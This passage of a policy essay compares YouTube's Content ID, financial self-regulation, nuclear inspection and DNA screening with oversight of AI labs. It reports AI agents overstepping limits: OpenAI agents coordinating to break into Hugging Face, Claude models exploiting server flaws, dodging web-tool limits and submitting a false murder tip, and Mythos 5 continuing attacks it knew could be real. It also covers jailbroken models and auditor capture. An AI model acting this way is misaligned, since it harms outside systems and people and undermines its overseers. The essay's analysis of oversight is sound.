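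In October 2026, the musician Samantha Shokin found that YouTube had removed her recording of a Bulgarian folk song and given her a copyright strike. The song is in the public domain, and her video had 125,000 views. The complaint came from Media Nov, a company that runs hundreds of channels of AI-made material and advertises automated takedowns. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that YouTube rejected both of her counter-notices. *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (Novaknown, 2026) adds that Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of a reporter's email.

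This may have been an honest mistake. A company had sold Shokin's voice in a sample pack, and dozens of songs had used it. If Media Nov held the rights to one of those songs, its software could have mistaken her original for a copy. That would make Media Nov harder to punish under section 512(f), but Shokin would still have lost her video.

YouTube's rules on AI imitations give accusers less to gain than Content ID does. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a successful likeness claim still pays the claimant nothing and does not put a strike on the uploader's channel. In August 2026, YouTube announced that uploaders would see who had filed a claim and could dispute it on grounds including that the footage was real. A scheme like MediaMuv's would earn nothing under these rules, but people who only want a video removed still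 have a reason to file false claims.

### False reports and false identities at AI labs

False accusers have even less to gain from reporting users to AI labs. The labs do not pay for reports, and they find most misuse with their own classifiers. They can also check a report against the account's conversations, whereas YouTube cannot look up who owns a song. A false report that a stranger asked about weapons would probably achieve little if the lab checked those conversations.

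A business rival has a stronger motive, because a ban on a startup could send its customers to the rival. The rival could also pose as a customer and misuse the startup's product, so that the lab finds real breaches on the startup's account. A lab can reduce this risk by identifying the responsible end user before it punishes the startup.

Impersonation is a greater danger for labs than false reports. MediaMuv reached Content ID through a company that YouTube trusted, and a banned user could steal or buy access to someone else's AI account. The lab would see a customer in good standing. When it noticed the misuse, it might ban the real owner, who would have to appeal, while the abuser could move on to another account. If a replacement costs $20 and gives a criminal $100 worth of use before the next ban, bans alone will not stop the trade in accounts. Anthropic's ban figures do not show how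 common this is.

False credentials could do the most harm. A criminal who wants Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 has a reason to pose as a cybersecurity or biomedical research organization. MediaMuv fooled YouTube for years with forged documents, but a court could order its founders to repay some of the money. No such remedy exists for an attack with a biological weapon. Labs therefore have a better case than YouTube for strict checks before they grant access, even if the checks turn away some honest applicants.

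### Deterring abuse at a tolerable cost

Random checks can guard against fraud on MediaMuv's scale with little work. Suppose YouTube had picked one in every 10,000 newly claimed songs, found the artist's contact details itself, and asked the artist who owned the rights. With 50,000 false claims, it would have checked about five of MediaMuv's songs, with an over 99% chance of checking at least one. Forged documents would not have helped, because YouTube would have been asking the real artist. YouTube could also hold a new claimant's revenue for a few months, although honest newcomers would have to wait for their money too.

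Random checks would almost never catch someone like Brady, who sent only dozens of notices. His victims knew about the extortion immediately but had to go public before YouTube acted, and Shokin needed a reporter's help. They needed someone at YouTube who could review the evidence and suspend a strike. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 267,000 web form counter-notices in 2025 would take about 89,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 full-time employees. The company could afford this, since it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools.

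Labs could check credentials in the same way. Before granting Dana access to a restricted model, a lab could call the hospital's published number and ask whether she runs its computer security. The call would take both sides a few minutes and expose most forged letters. It would not stop a dishonest employee or someone who later stole Dana's password, so the lab would still have to watch how approved customers used the model.

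## Who gains control of the rules

MediaMuv and Brady had to lie to make money from YouTube's copyright system, but a company that can shape the system has no need to. Capture means that a body that makes rules or checks compliance ends up serving the companies it should restrain, or the ones it favors. Companies can steer such a body by writing the standard, controlling who has access, paying the checker, or pressuring whoever runs the system.

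Capture is easier to allege than to prove, because a rule that suits a powerful company may simply be a good rule. Better evidence of capture would be a rule that changed after the company objected, or a checker that kept overlooking misconduct others had found.

### Who writes the standard

Content ID applies the rightsholder's instruction before anyone considers fair use. For short clips, YouTube could instead have left the money with the uploader by default until someone at the record label had watched the video. The labels would then have lost revenue and spent staff time on reviews.

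The big labels can resist such a change because YouTube needs their music. When license talks with Warner Music broke down in December 2008, Warner's videos came off the site for about nine months, until the two companies reached a deal. If Ana removed her channel in protest, it would have little effect on YouTube. A label can negotiate the price of its catalog and how Content ID treats matches together, but the contracts are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of Content ID's design came from these talks.

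The record is clearer for the June 2026 executive order on testing AI models before release. A May draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. PPC Land cites a consultant's account that Trump put off signing it after industry pushback, including from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The order he signed after those objections allows 30 days, and the headline of Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) is a fair description. Thirty days may be enough, since nobody has shown how long a good test takes. Trump also had his own reasons for wanting a light rule.

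Under Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body, AI labs would also help write the tests. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a post on the blog From the Trenches, points out that the body would at first consult the labs on its tests and only "eventually" build its own secret ones. The post recommends secret tests from the first day, written by engineers on the body's own staff. That seems right as a goal, but many of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for the labs, so the body would first have to hire them away.

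The same post warns about the threshold at which a model counts as frontier, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency roughly triples every year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $3.7 million in three years. If the threshold depended on capability and nobody raised it, small companies would soon face rules designed for large ones. Large labs would have little reason to complain, since they could more easily afford the compliance staff. But a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it, so raising the threshold to help small companies could also let dangerous models through. Someone with no stake in the market should decide whether to raise it.

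### Who gets access

In 2025, rightsholders who used Content ID averaged about 562,000 claims each, while those who used YouTube's open web form removed about nine videos each. Some of this gap reflects how much popular material the large companies own, but Content ID also does the searching for them.

In July 2020, Maria Schneider, a Grammy-winning jazz composer, filed a proposed class action against YouTube, *Schneider v. YouTube*. She argued that YouTube protected large rightsholders with Content ID and left everyone else to search for copies and report them by hand. YouTube responded that her publishing agent already used Content ID for her music.

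YouTube also accused her fellow plaintiff, a company called Pirate Monitor, of uploading about 2,000 videos through accounts opened under false names and then asking YouTube to remove them, hoping to build the record it needed to get into Content ID. Pirate Monitor dropped its claims in 2021, and other small rightsholders joined the case. If YouTube's account was true, it supported the company's argument that it has to restrict access to Content ID.

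In May 2023 the judge refused to let the case proceed as a class action, largely because each owner would have to prove ownership and infringement work by work. Schneider and the remaining plaintiffs could still pursue their own claims, but they permanently dropped them the next month, just before the trial, so no jury decided whether YouTube had treated small rightsholders unlawfully.

The refusal to certify a class matters beyond this case because thousands of small rightsholders might each lose a few hundred dollars a year, which is too little to pay for a lawsuit. A major label can afford to sue and can threaten to withdraw its catalog. The gap that Bechtold and colleagues found between independent and major labels is good evidence that restricted access favors large companies, although it doesn't show that YouTube restricted access for that purpose.

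### Who pays the checker

FINRA shows that a checker can punish many of the firms that pay for it. In 2012 it brought 1,541 disciplinary actions, expelled 30 firms and barred 294 people from the industry. Tierney (2024), in *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars*, found that FINRA has prioritized barring brokers in cases of overt dishonesty and harm to investors.

Andrew Tuch (2015), in *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*, looked at a more powerful group. Investment bankers advise companies on mergers and on selling shares, and a single deal can earn their firm tens of millions of dollars. They have to follow FINRA's rules too. Tuch collected every FINRA disciplinary case from January 2008 to June 2013 and found the following:

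- FINRA sanctioned 4,116 people, of whom 18 were investment bankers. Only 10 of the 18 had wronged their clients.
- It sanctioned 1,645 firms, but only seven of them for misconduct by their investment bankers.
- It sanctioned no banker for advice on a merger involving a public company or on a registered share offering, the most important deals these bankers handle.

FINRA failed to act on misconduct by investment bankers that was described in published court opinions, so good behavior alone cannot explain its inaction. The Delaware Court of Chancery hears many disputes over mergers. In 2011, for example, it found that a company's bankers had secretly manipulated its sale so that their firm could earn lucrative fees. Tuch looked up the bankers whom Delaware judges had criticized and found no disciplinary action on any of their records.

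It is less clear that members' fees caused this. Tuch discusses capture, but he also blames FINRA's limited power to demand documents, its very general rules, its lack of expertise in investment banking and its stated priority of protecting investors. FINRA also tends to wait for clients to complain. He concludes that the system is failing but should be kept, because an industry body can write more detailed rules than a court or government agency. He suggests FINRA start by following up on misconduct that judges identify.

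PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* goes further and argues that the industry has substantial control over FINRA even though public governors outnumber industry ones. PIABA is an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, so its members have an interest in stricter rules for brokers. Tuch's data are stronger evidence, but they end in 2013 and may not describe FINRA today. They are still a warning for an AI version of FINRA, whose few members would resemble Wall Street's leading investment banks more than the thousands of small brokers FINRA regularly punishes.

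A checker can also depend on a company without taking a fee. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate how the agents behaved.

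*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) discloses that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits. METR could not have spent the credits on salaries. It used them to have AI models read some 1,300 very long transcripts, which made the investigators depend on OpenAI's models, including one that had taken part in the attack. One AI analyst described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious, though the researchers found no sign that it did so deliberately. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned that their reliance on the credits could weaken the investigation.

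OpenAI's control over access probably mattered more than the credits. It chose the dates the team could examine, and the inquiry covered seven set questions. Earlier incidents and OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact any confidential information, but it agreed to let the team describe the broad terms of the arrangement.

In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future. They say these concerns affected their judgment calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. This is public only because the investigators disclosed it, and it is some of the most direct evidence of how a checker can become cautious without being paid.

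Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions. They report that OpenAI invited them back twice, extending a planned two-day visit to six days, and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes their work as a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

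On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* disagreed about how valuable the report was. One argued that nobody should call it independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the team again. Another thought it was much better than having only the company's own account. Both have a point, since the report told the public a great deal but OpenAI limited the questions it could answer.

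### Who counts as an independent auditor

This problem will soon affect the six companies that signed the White House accord, since each is to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not define who may do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A lab could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, or agree on a scope so narrow that the auditor never looks at the worst risks.

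Desai's company sells AI assessments and would gain from rules that favor accredited firms, but her criticism of the accord is sound. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside review of the auditors' work. Strict qualifications could exclude small nonprofits like METR, so it matters who sets them.

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a different arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish what they found. The company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavorable.

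In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko put the plan to two skeptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to staff more than they need documents. But he thinks evaluators who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust the right to redact. Chiodo's two points are hard to reconcile, because an auditor who talks to the staff often enough to understand them will probably come to like some of them.

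### Who can pressure the operator

A powerful customer can demand an exception to a company's strict rule. The US Defense Department had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million when the two disagreed over the company's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop the bans by a deadline in late February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The department also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours and said the agreement contained similar limits.

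Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Both rulings were interim, so neither settled whether the government may punish a lab for holding to its usage policy. By September, relations had improved enough for Anthropic to sign the White House accord.

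The department argued on democratic grounds that the law, not a private supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. People who object to unelected companies making rules for everyone else might agree with the department's principle. But the department threatened the company's business instead of asking Congress to settle the question. A lab that depended more on government contracts might have given in, and the public might never have heard about it.

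Rivals can also put pressure on one another or agree on rules that suit them all. Amodei's essay also called on the industry to slow down. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

If the labs agreed to slow down together, subscribers might pay the same price for products that improved more slowly, and the leading labs might keep their lead more easily. But executives who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily agreed to act on it, and US antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement. A slowdown might also protect people who aren't customers, and a suit over subscribers' losses isn't designed to weigh that benefit.

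Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so labs could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could let labs share test results and warnings about dangerous flaws while leaving agreements on prices or release dates open to challenge. Without guidance, a lab's lawyers may advise against useful conversations, and a lab that doesn't want to cooperate can use antitrust law as an excuse.

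### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate work. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

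This supports two remedies, pooled funding and appointment by someone other than the audited company. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much each change contributed. The experiment also relied on technicians being able to return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but AI evaluators have no agreed measurement of how dangerous a model is. A second team could at least repeat the first team's tests and compare the results.

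US accounting offers a partial precedent for pooled funding. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Tuch notes that, unlike FINRA, the board can compel outsiders to produce documents and testimony and does not get its money from its members. A similar board for AI could collect a levy from the labs and use it to pay evaluators. METR could then have bought its own $400,000 of computing, perhaps from a different lab. But it would still have needed OpenAI's permission to see the transcripts, so pooled funding without a legal right of access would leave OpenAI in control of the inquiry.

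Public appointment could take several forms. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to Stan, but it is too early to judge their work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It would be more independent of the labs but not of the government, and after the Defense Department dispute, a lab might reasonably fear that officials would choose a harsh auditor to punish it or a friendly one to reward it. Drawing auditors at random from a published list, as in Gujarat, would prevent both labs and officials from choosing them. This would require a long enough list, and few people can do this work.

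Rotation means replacing the auditor every few years, before the relationship becomes too comfortable. The United States requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to change after five years, and the EU generally requires companies to change audit firms after ten. Research on changing firms has produced mixed results, partly because a new auditor takes time to learn the business. A new auditor would have more to learn at an AI lab, whose systems may change completely in a year. Rotation also wouldn't stop a lab from choosing a lenient successor. Rotating individual evaluators off an embedded team every few months might be a less disruptive way to limit the friendships Chiodo worries about.

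There is less direct evidence for a duty to publish, but the Hugging Face inquiry shows why one would help. Readers could judge the report's independence because it disclosed the credits, the limits on scope and the worries about future access. California's audit law does not require any of this to be made public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for labs to log serious incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. A law could also require that someone other than the lab decide disputed redactions, and that security-sensitive details go to a government office cleared to read them.

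YouTube could publish more without endangering anyone. It could show uploaders the clip length at which each large rightsholder's policy takes effect, and report how often Content ID misses music from independent labels and from major ones. Pirates might trim their clips to stay under the limit, but Ana would know before she uploaded her review whether 25 seconds of a song would cost her the video's revenue.

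## Whether such systems can contain AI risk

A private system with honest auditors and fair appeals could still fail to prevent harm. Content ID had an easier job than AI safeguards have, because four conditions worked in YouTube's favor:

- Rightsholders supplied a copy of each work, so the software had something exact to compare uploads with.
- Every video on the site passed through YouTube's own computers, where the company could check it and act on it.
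- A miss cost the rightsholder money, which later advertising revenue or damages could replace.
- YouTube and the rightsholders both earned money from matches, so both wanted the system to work.

### Piracy on YouTube despite Content ID

Even under these conditions, many pirated videos get through. Adalytics, a firm that analyzes advertising campaigns, found about 9,000 suspected copyright violations on YouTube, with more than 250 million views in total. *YouTube pirates are cashing in on Hollywood's summer blockbusters* (Grant and Mickle, 2025) reports that these videos included films still in theaters, Netflix exclusives and live college football. More than 200,000 people watched a pirated copy of Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* in the days after the film opened. Uploaders cropped films or altered the footage to avoid detection, and YouTube recommended some of these videos on its homepage.

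YouTube's spokesman replied that nobody should call the videos illicit without checking what each rightsholder had chosen, since rightsholders let about 90% of flagged videos stay up. He also dismissed the research as an attempt to win customers for Adalytics. His first point is fair for short clips, but it is hard to believe that Disney wanted a free copy of a film online in its opening week. YouTube examined 200 of the videos at its own request and could have settled the matter by saying how many the owners had permitted, but it would not.

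The 9,000 videos are only the ones Adalytics noticed, so they don't show what share of piracy Content ID misses, and outsiders would struggle to work that out. AdExchanger quotes an advertising buyer who found that account operators had swapped pirated material for mundane placeholder posts, and that videos disappeared from his campaign reports within days.

Copyright holders can tolerate leaks on this scale. The pirated copy may have cost Disney millions of dollars, but the film grossed $361 million worldwide in its opening weekend.

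### The four conditions applied to AI

AI can do serious harm in at least three ways. In misuse, a person uses a model to hurt others, like the criminal who attacked Dana's hospital. In a lab accident, a model does damage while its developer is training, testing or using it internally. In a loss of control, a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and they cannot correct it or shut it down.

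| | Misuse | Accidents inside labs | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known thing to match | Partly | Partly, in records the lab keeps | No |
| One choke point | Only for models that run on the lab's computers | Yes | Only while the model stays on computers the lab controls |
| A loss money can repair | Yes for most fraud, no for mass deaths | Usually, so far | No |
| Profit for those who enforce | Weak | Moderate | Weak compared with the harm |

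Labs come closest to having a reference file in biology, where they can list dangerous pathogens and the methods for making them. Attack code is harder, as Dana's request showed. For loss of control, nobody has a real example to train a detector on, so developers must argue from indirect evidence. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic both defined this risk and assessed its own models for it.

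Accidents should be the easiest risk for a lab to contain, because the lab runs the tests and can disconnect them from the internet. It has much less control over misuse once people can get similar help elsewhere. If a model copied itself to outside computers, the lab could no longer control access to it.

The profit motive is also weaker than in copyright, because a lab would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a lab $500 million in sales and cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The testing would save the world $10 billion on average. If the lab is worth $300 billion and the catastrophe would wipe it out, the testing would save its shareholders only $300 million on average, so they would do better without it.

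### What Anthropic caught late

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's reports show that a lab can take a long time to notice when this happens.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four break-ins that Anthropic had reported before the White House accord, all of which happened during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the tests were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains.

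Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test, and found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while preparing files for METR. This set contained a fourth case, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious.

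The company next looked for milder cases, and on October 9 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around tokens or fees that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and called the real-world impact minimal.

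Most of these tasks were unrelated to hacking. Park's Korean-language summary of the report (2026) describes a science task that required a public tool on a university's server. When the tool returned an error, Claude used a flaw in the server's software to run the calculation there anyway. Anthropic calls this "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it should stop.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia while making up and performing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from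 Anthropic AI*).

Anthropic deserves credit for looking for these cases and publishing them. It also cut web access in all its internal tests, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). But Anthropic found these actions after they had affected other people's systems, whereas Content ID checks a video before anyone sees it. In Philadelphia, the website's spam handling, rather than Anthropic's safeguards, stopped the tip.

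Giving the tests to a public body would not necessarily have helped. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on while it tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with the usual safeguards off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in these tests.

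None of this amounts to loss of control. In the four hacking cases, Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned exercises and never hid evidence or tried to coordinate with other agents. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

Anthropic and OpenAI responded by slowing or pausing some training and releases, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither was stopping altogether. Each lab decided for itself how long to pause.

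### Attackers beyond the labs' rules

A lab can enforce its usage policy only on people who use its own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. No company can see what they ask the model or cut off their access.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and break in with little human help. The agency says attackers combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell access to a lab's model without the lab's permission, so banning one customer may only send them to another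 seller. Underground markets also sell jailbroken models and AI hacking services, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

Open models can be useful without being the best. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January. The model was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released about six to nine weeks earlier, but it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports that the UK AI Security Institute has warned that open models could soon gain cyber capabilities similar to those of restricted models. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that company guardrails will not work in the long term because small,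 cheap models will run on people's own computers.

YouTube has more leverage over people who break its rules than Anthropic does, because pirates who leave the site lose access to its enormous audience. A hacker can stop using Claude and lose very little if another model writes attack code almost as well.

The White House accord has the same gap, since it does not restrain a developer in China or an American company that did not sign.

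The NCSC's report also shows that people outside AI labs can defend against attacks. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and the agency said good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Dana can protect her hospital from many of these attacks by installing updates promptly and deleting old passwords, but no equivalent precaution would protect a city from a new virus.

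### Mutual inspection of nuclear plants

Other industries have tried to prevent harm that money cannot repair. The US nuclear industry had perhaps the most success. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

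Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO staff and experienced employees of other utilities spend about two weeks at each plant. They interview workers, watch them work and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO has announced the grades at meetings of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the people whose businesses the plant endangered. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

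Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators improved their equipment.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO criticized the plant for years, but its managers made few changes. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints about the managers to the company's board, and the top executives left.

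INPO and the NRC could still miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. Years of inspections by both bodies had failed to catch it. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages employees to speak frankly but prevents people who live near a plant from seeing its grade.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

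In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care a few years later. Members had to adopt codes covering pollution, accidents, transport and dealings with local communities. At first, companies reported their own progress without outside checks, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

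Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other companies, using data on about 3,600 US plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and adjusted for its size and industry. Members polluted more than comparable nonmembers and improved more slowly after the program began. King and Lenox concluded that such a program is difficult to maintain without penalties, because a company can benefit from the reputation of membership without paying for the work.

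Later research was more mixed. In two 2013 studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that Responsible Care raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but cut their accidents by about two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. If so, an AI lab might be much better at preventing attacks on its own computers than at preventing its models from harming strangers.

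The association later required members to get outside certification, so the early results do not necessarily describe the program today.

### Screening of synthetic DNA

DNA order screening is the closest of these systems to Content ID. Researchers can order custom DNA by mail, and someone could try to buy the genes of a dangerous virus this way. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, compare orders with a database of known threats and check who the customer is. A person reviews flagged orders, and the company can refuse to fill them.

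The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but a buyer who wants a dangerous gene needs only one seller outside the group. Sellers that skip the checks can also deliver faster and charge less.

Even sellers that screen can miss disguised orders. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that they had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using simple tricks to disguise the orders, and that 36 suppliers sent fragments. The researchers had arranged the test with the FBI, and the fragments were harmless as delivered.

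AI gives attackers another way to disguise an order. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software no longer recognized the genes for them. The team privately told the software makers, who improved their tools before publication. The updated tools caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. The makers responded much faster than Congress could have, but the update helps only sellers that screen their orders.

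Legal pressure on sellers to screen has been weak. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At that time, no federal law required all US sellers to screen. Members of Congress have proposed such a law, and the European Commission proposed binding rules for Europe in December 2025.

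### Why the nuclear system did better

Nuclear utilities share liability for accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Each utility therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. Chemical companies, DNA sellers and AI labs have no such arrangement. Ball's plan would create a mild version for AI labs, since they would lose their legal protection if their certifier lost its license.

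INPO can also impose a serious penalty. A utility that lost its membership would have trouble keeping the insurance that the NRC requires reactor owners to carry. By contrast, an AI lab could leave the Frontier Model Forum and keep selling its models.

The NRC's power to close plants made INPO's criticism much harder to ignore. The US government briefly played a similar role in AI when it held up new models in the summer of 2026.

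Three cases cannot show which of these features mattered most. The nuclear industry also had advantages that no agreement among labs could reproduce. In the 1980s most utilities had local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without helping a competitor. Reactors could not be copied and distributed the way model weights can, and a new company could not open one without the government noticing. A nuclear-style inspection scheme might therefore work fairly well against accidents at a handful of large labs but do very little about open-weight models.

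### How much a partial barrier is worth

Supporters of lab safeguards can accept all these limits and still argue that safeguards help without stopping every attacker. Delaying an attack is useful if it gives someone time to intervene. An attacker who cannot get a restricted model has to use a weaker one, pay a reseller or spend time looking for a jailbreak. Each of these makes the attack harder or more expensive and gives the attacker another chance to make a mistake.

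Some evidence supports this reply. Anthropic (2026) reports that in about six months it disrupted a series of cyber operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and political activists, who were still using a monitored service even though open models were available. Software makers also used the time they had, issuing patches at record rates in the months after a June warning from Western intelligence agencies. By late September, Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. But in November the NCSC described a rise, which suggests that the respite was short.

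The number of operations a lab stops is a poor measure of the barrier's value. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid its monitoring. A lab that bans 100 hackers has prevented little if 95 of them then carry out the same attacks with an open model.

A better test would measure what attackers lose when a lab refuses to help them. Researchers could recruit people with similar skills, give them the same hacking exercise on a sealed network, and randomly assign each person the lab's strongest model without safeguards, the same model with safeguards, or the best open-weight model. Suppose 60% succeed with the unrestricted model, 20% with the safeguarded one and 50% with the open one. The safeguards would cut success by 40 percentage points if attackers could use only the lab's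 model, but by only 10 points if they could switch to the open one. Researchers would have to repeat the exercise with each major open release, because the 10-point gap could close within months.

Agencies that investigate attacks could also record which model the attacker used and how the attacker got it, where the evidence shows this. If the price of resold accounts rose after labs tightened their checks, that would suggest the checks were working. Software makers could assess whether the delay is useful by counting how many of the flaws found with a restricted model were fixed before an open model could find them.

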